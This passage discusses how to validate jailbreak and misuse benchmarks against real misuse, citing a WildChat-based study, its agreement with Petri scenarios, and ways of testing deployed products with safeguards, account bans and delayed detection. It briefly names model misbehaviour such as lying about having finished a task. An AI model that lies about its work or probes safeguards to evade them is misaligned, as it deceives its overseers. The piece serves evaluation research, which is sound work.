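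This study comes closer to testing predictive validity than most work on jailbreaks, because it compares a score with something measured in real use. It is mainly about misalignment, meaning a model's own bad behaviour, such as lying about having finished a task, although 11 of the 19 categories concern forbidden content, including biological risks and help with violent wrongdoing. But the test does not search for attacks, and the people in WildChat had agreed to let others publish their conversations, which someone planning a crime has an obvious reason not to do. The outcome is also a judge's verdict on an answer, with no evidence of whether anyone used the answer to do harm.

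Six behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps, had prediction errors about 37 times as large as the other behaviours did. Most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used an agentic tool, so a test based on short public chats may be weakest for the kind of cyber misuse that developers most often record.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared their ranking of 11 models from several companies with the ranking from Petri, a set of invented scenarios meant to expose serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this may be because both tests mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. If so, a good score on either would be weak evidence that a model avoids rare, serious failures. Agreement between two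 jailbreak benchmarks has the same problem, and it can't replace a comparison with actual misuse.

### Testing the deployed system

For their comparison, Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's usual safeguards in place, so the results apply to the product and not just the model. A jailbreak test can do the same by sending its prompts through the service that customers use. The tester should also run the model without the safeguards where the company allows it. If 40% of attacks succeed on the model and 0.4% on the product, a reader can see how much the product relies on its safeguards and how often attacks could succeed if they failed.

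Safeguards outside the model can change while the model stays the same, so the date of a test matters. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic now blocks some cyber requests in real time on its most capable models. It also handles riskier requests that might have legitimate defensive uses through a programme that verifies who is asking. An unverified user and a verified security engineer can therefore get different answers to the same prompt, and a benchmark run from one type of account won't show what the other would receive.

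Some safeguards work only after the model has answered. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few messages reach the neural network at the end. Facebook also delays its response, so spammers can't easily tell what led to their detection. A test that ends when the model answers would not count the spammers such a system catches later.

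For a chat product, the tester can continue until the company acts against the account and record how many harmful answers the tester received before then. The company should agree not to treat the test accounts specially. The test should also include tasks spread over several conversations. Harmless tasks of similar length should be mixed in to check whether the company also bans harmless users, since it could catch every attacker by banning everyone who asks many questions about biology.

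Developers are best placed to find out whether any of these scores predict misuse, since they hold the records. Before releasing a model, a company could write down its attack success rate for each type of misuse, with and without the safeguards. After six months, it could take a random sample of conversations, have people identify the attempts at misuse, and calculate how often those attempts got a useful answer. The sample needs to be random because looking only at banned accounts would miss the misuse that the company's detectors failed to find. For rare kinds of misuse, the company would need either a very large sample or one that focuses on risky topics, with the results corrected for that focus. It would not have to release any conversations. Sheahan and Carroll published only overall rates and comparisons, which were enough to show where their public test worked and where it failed.
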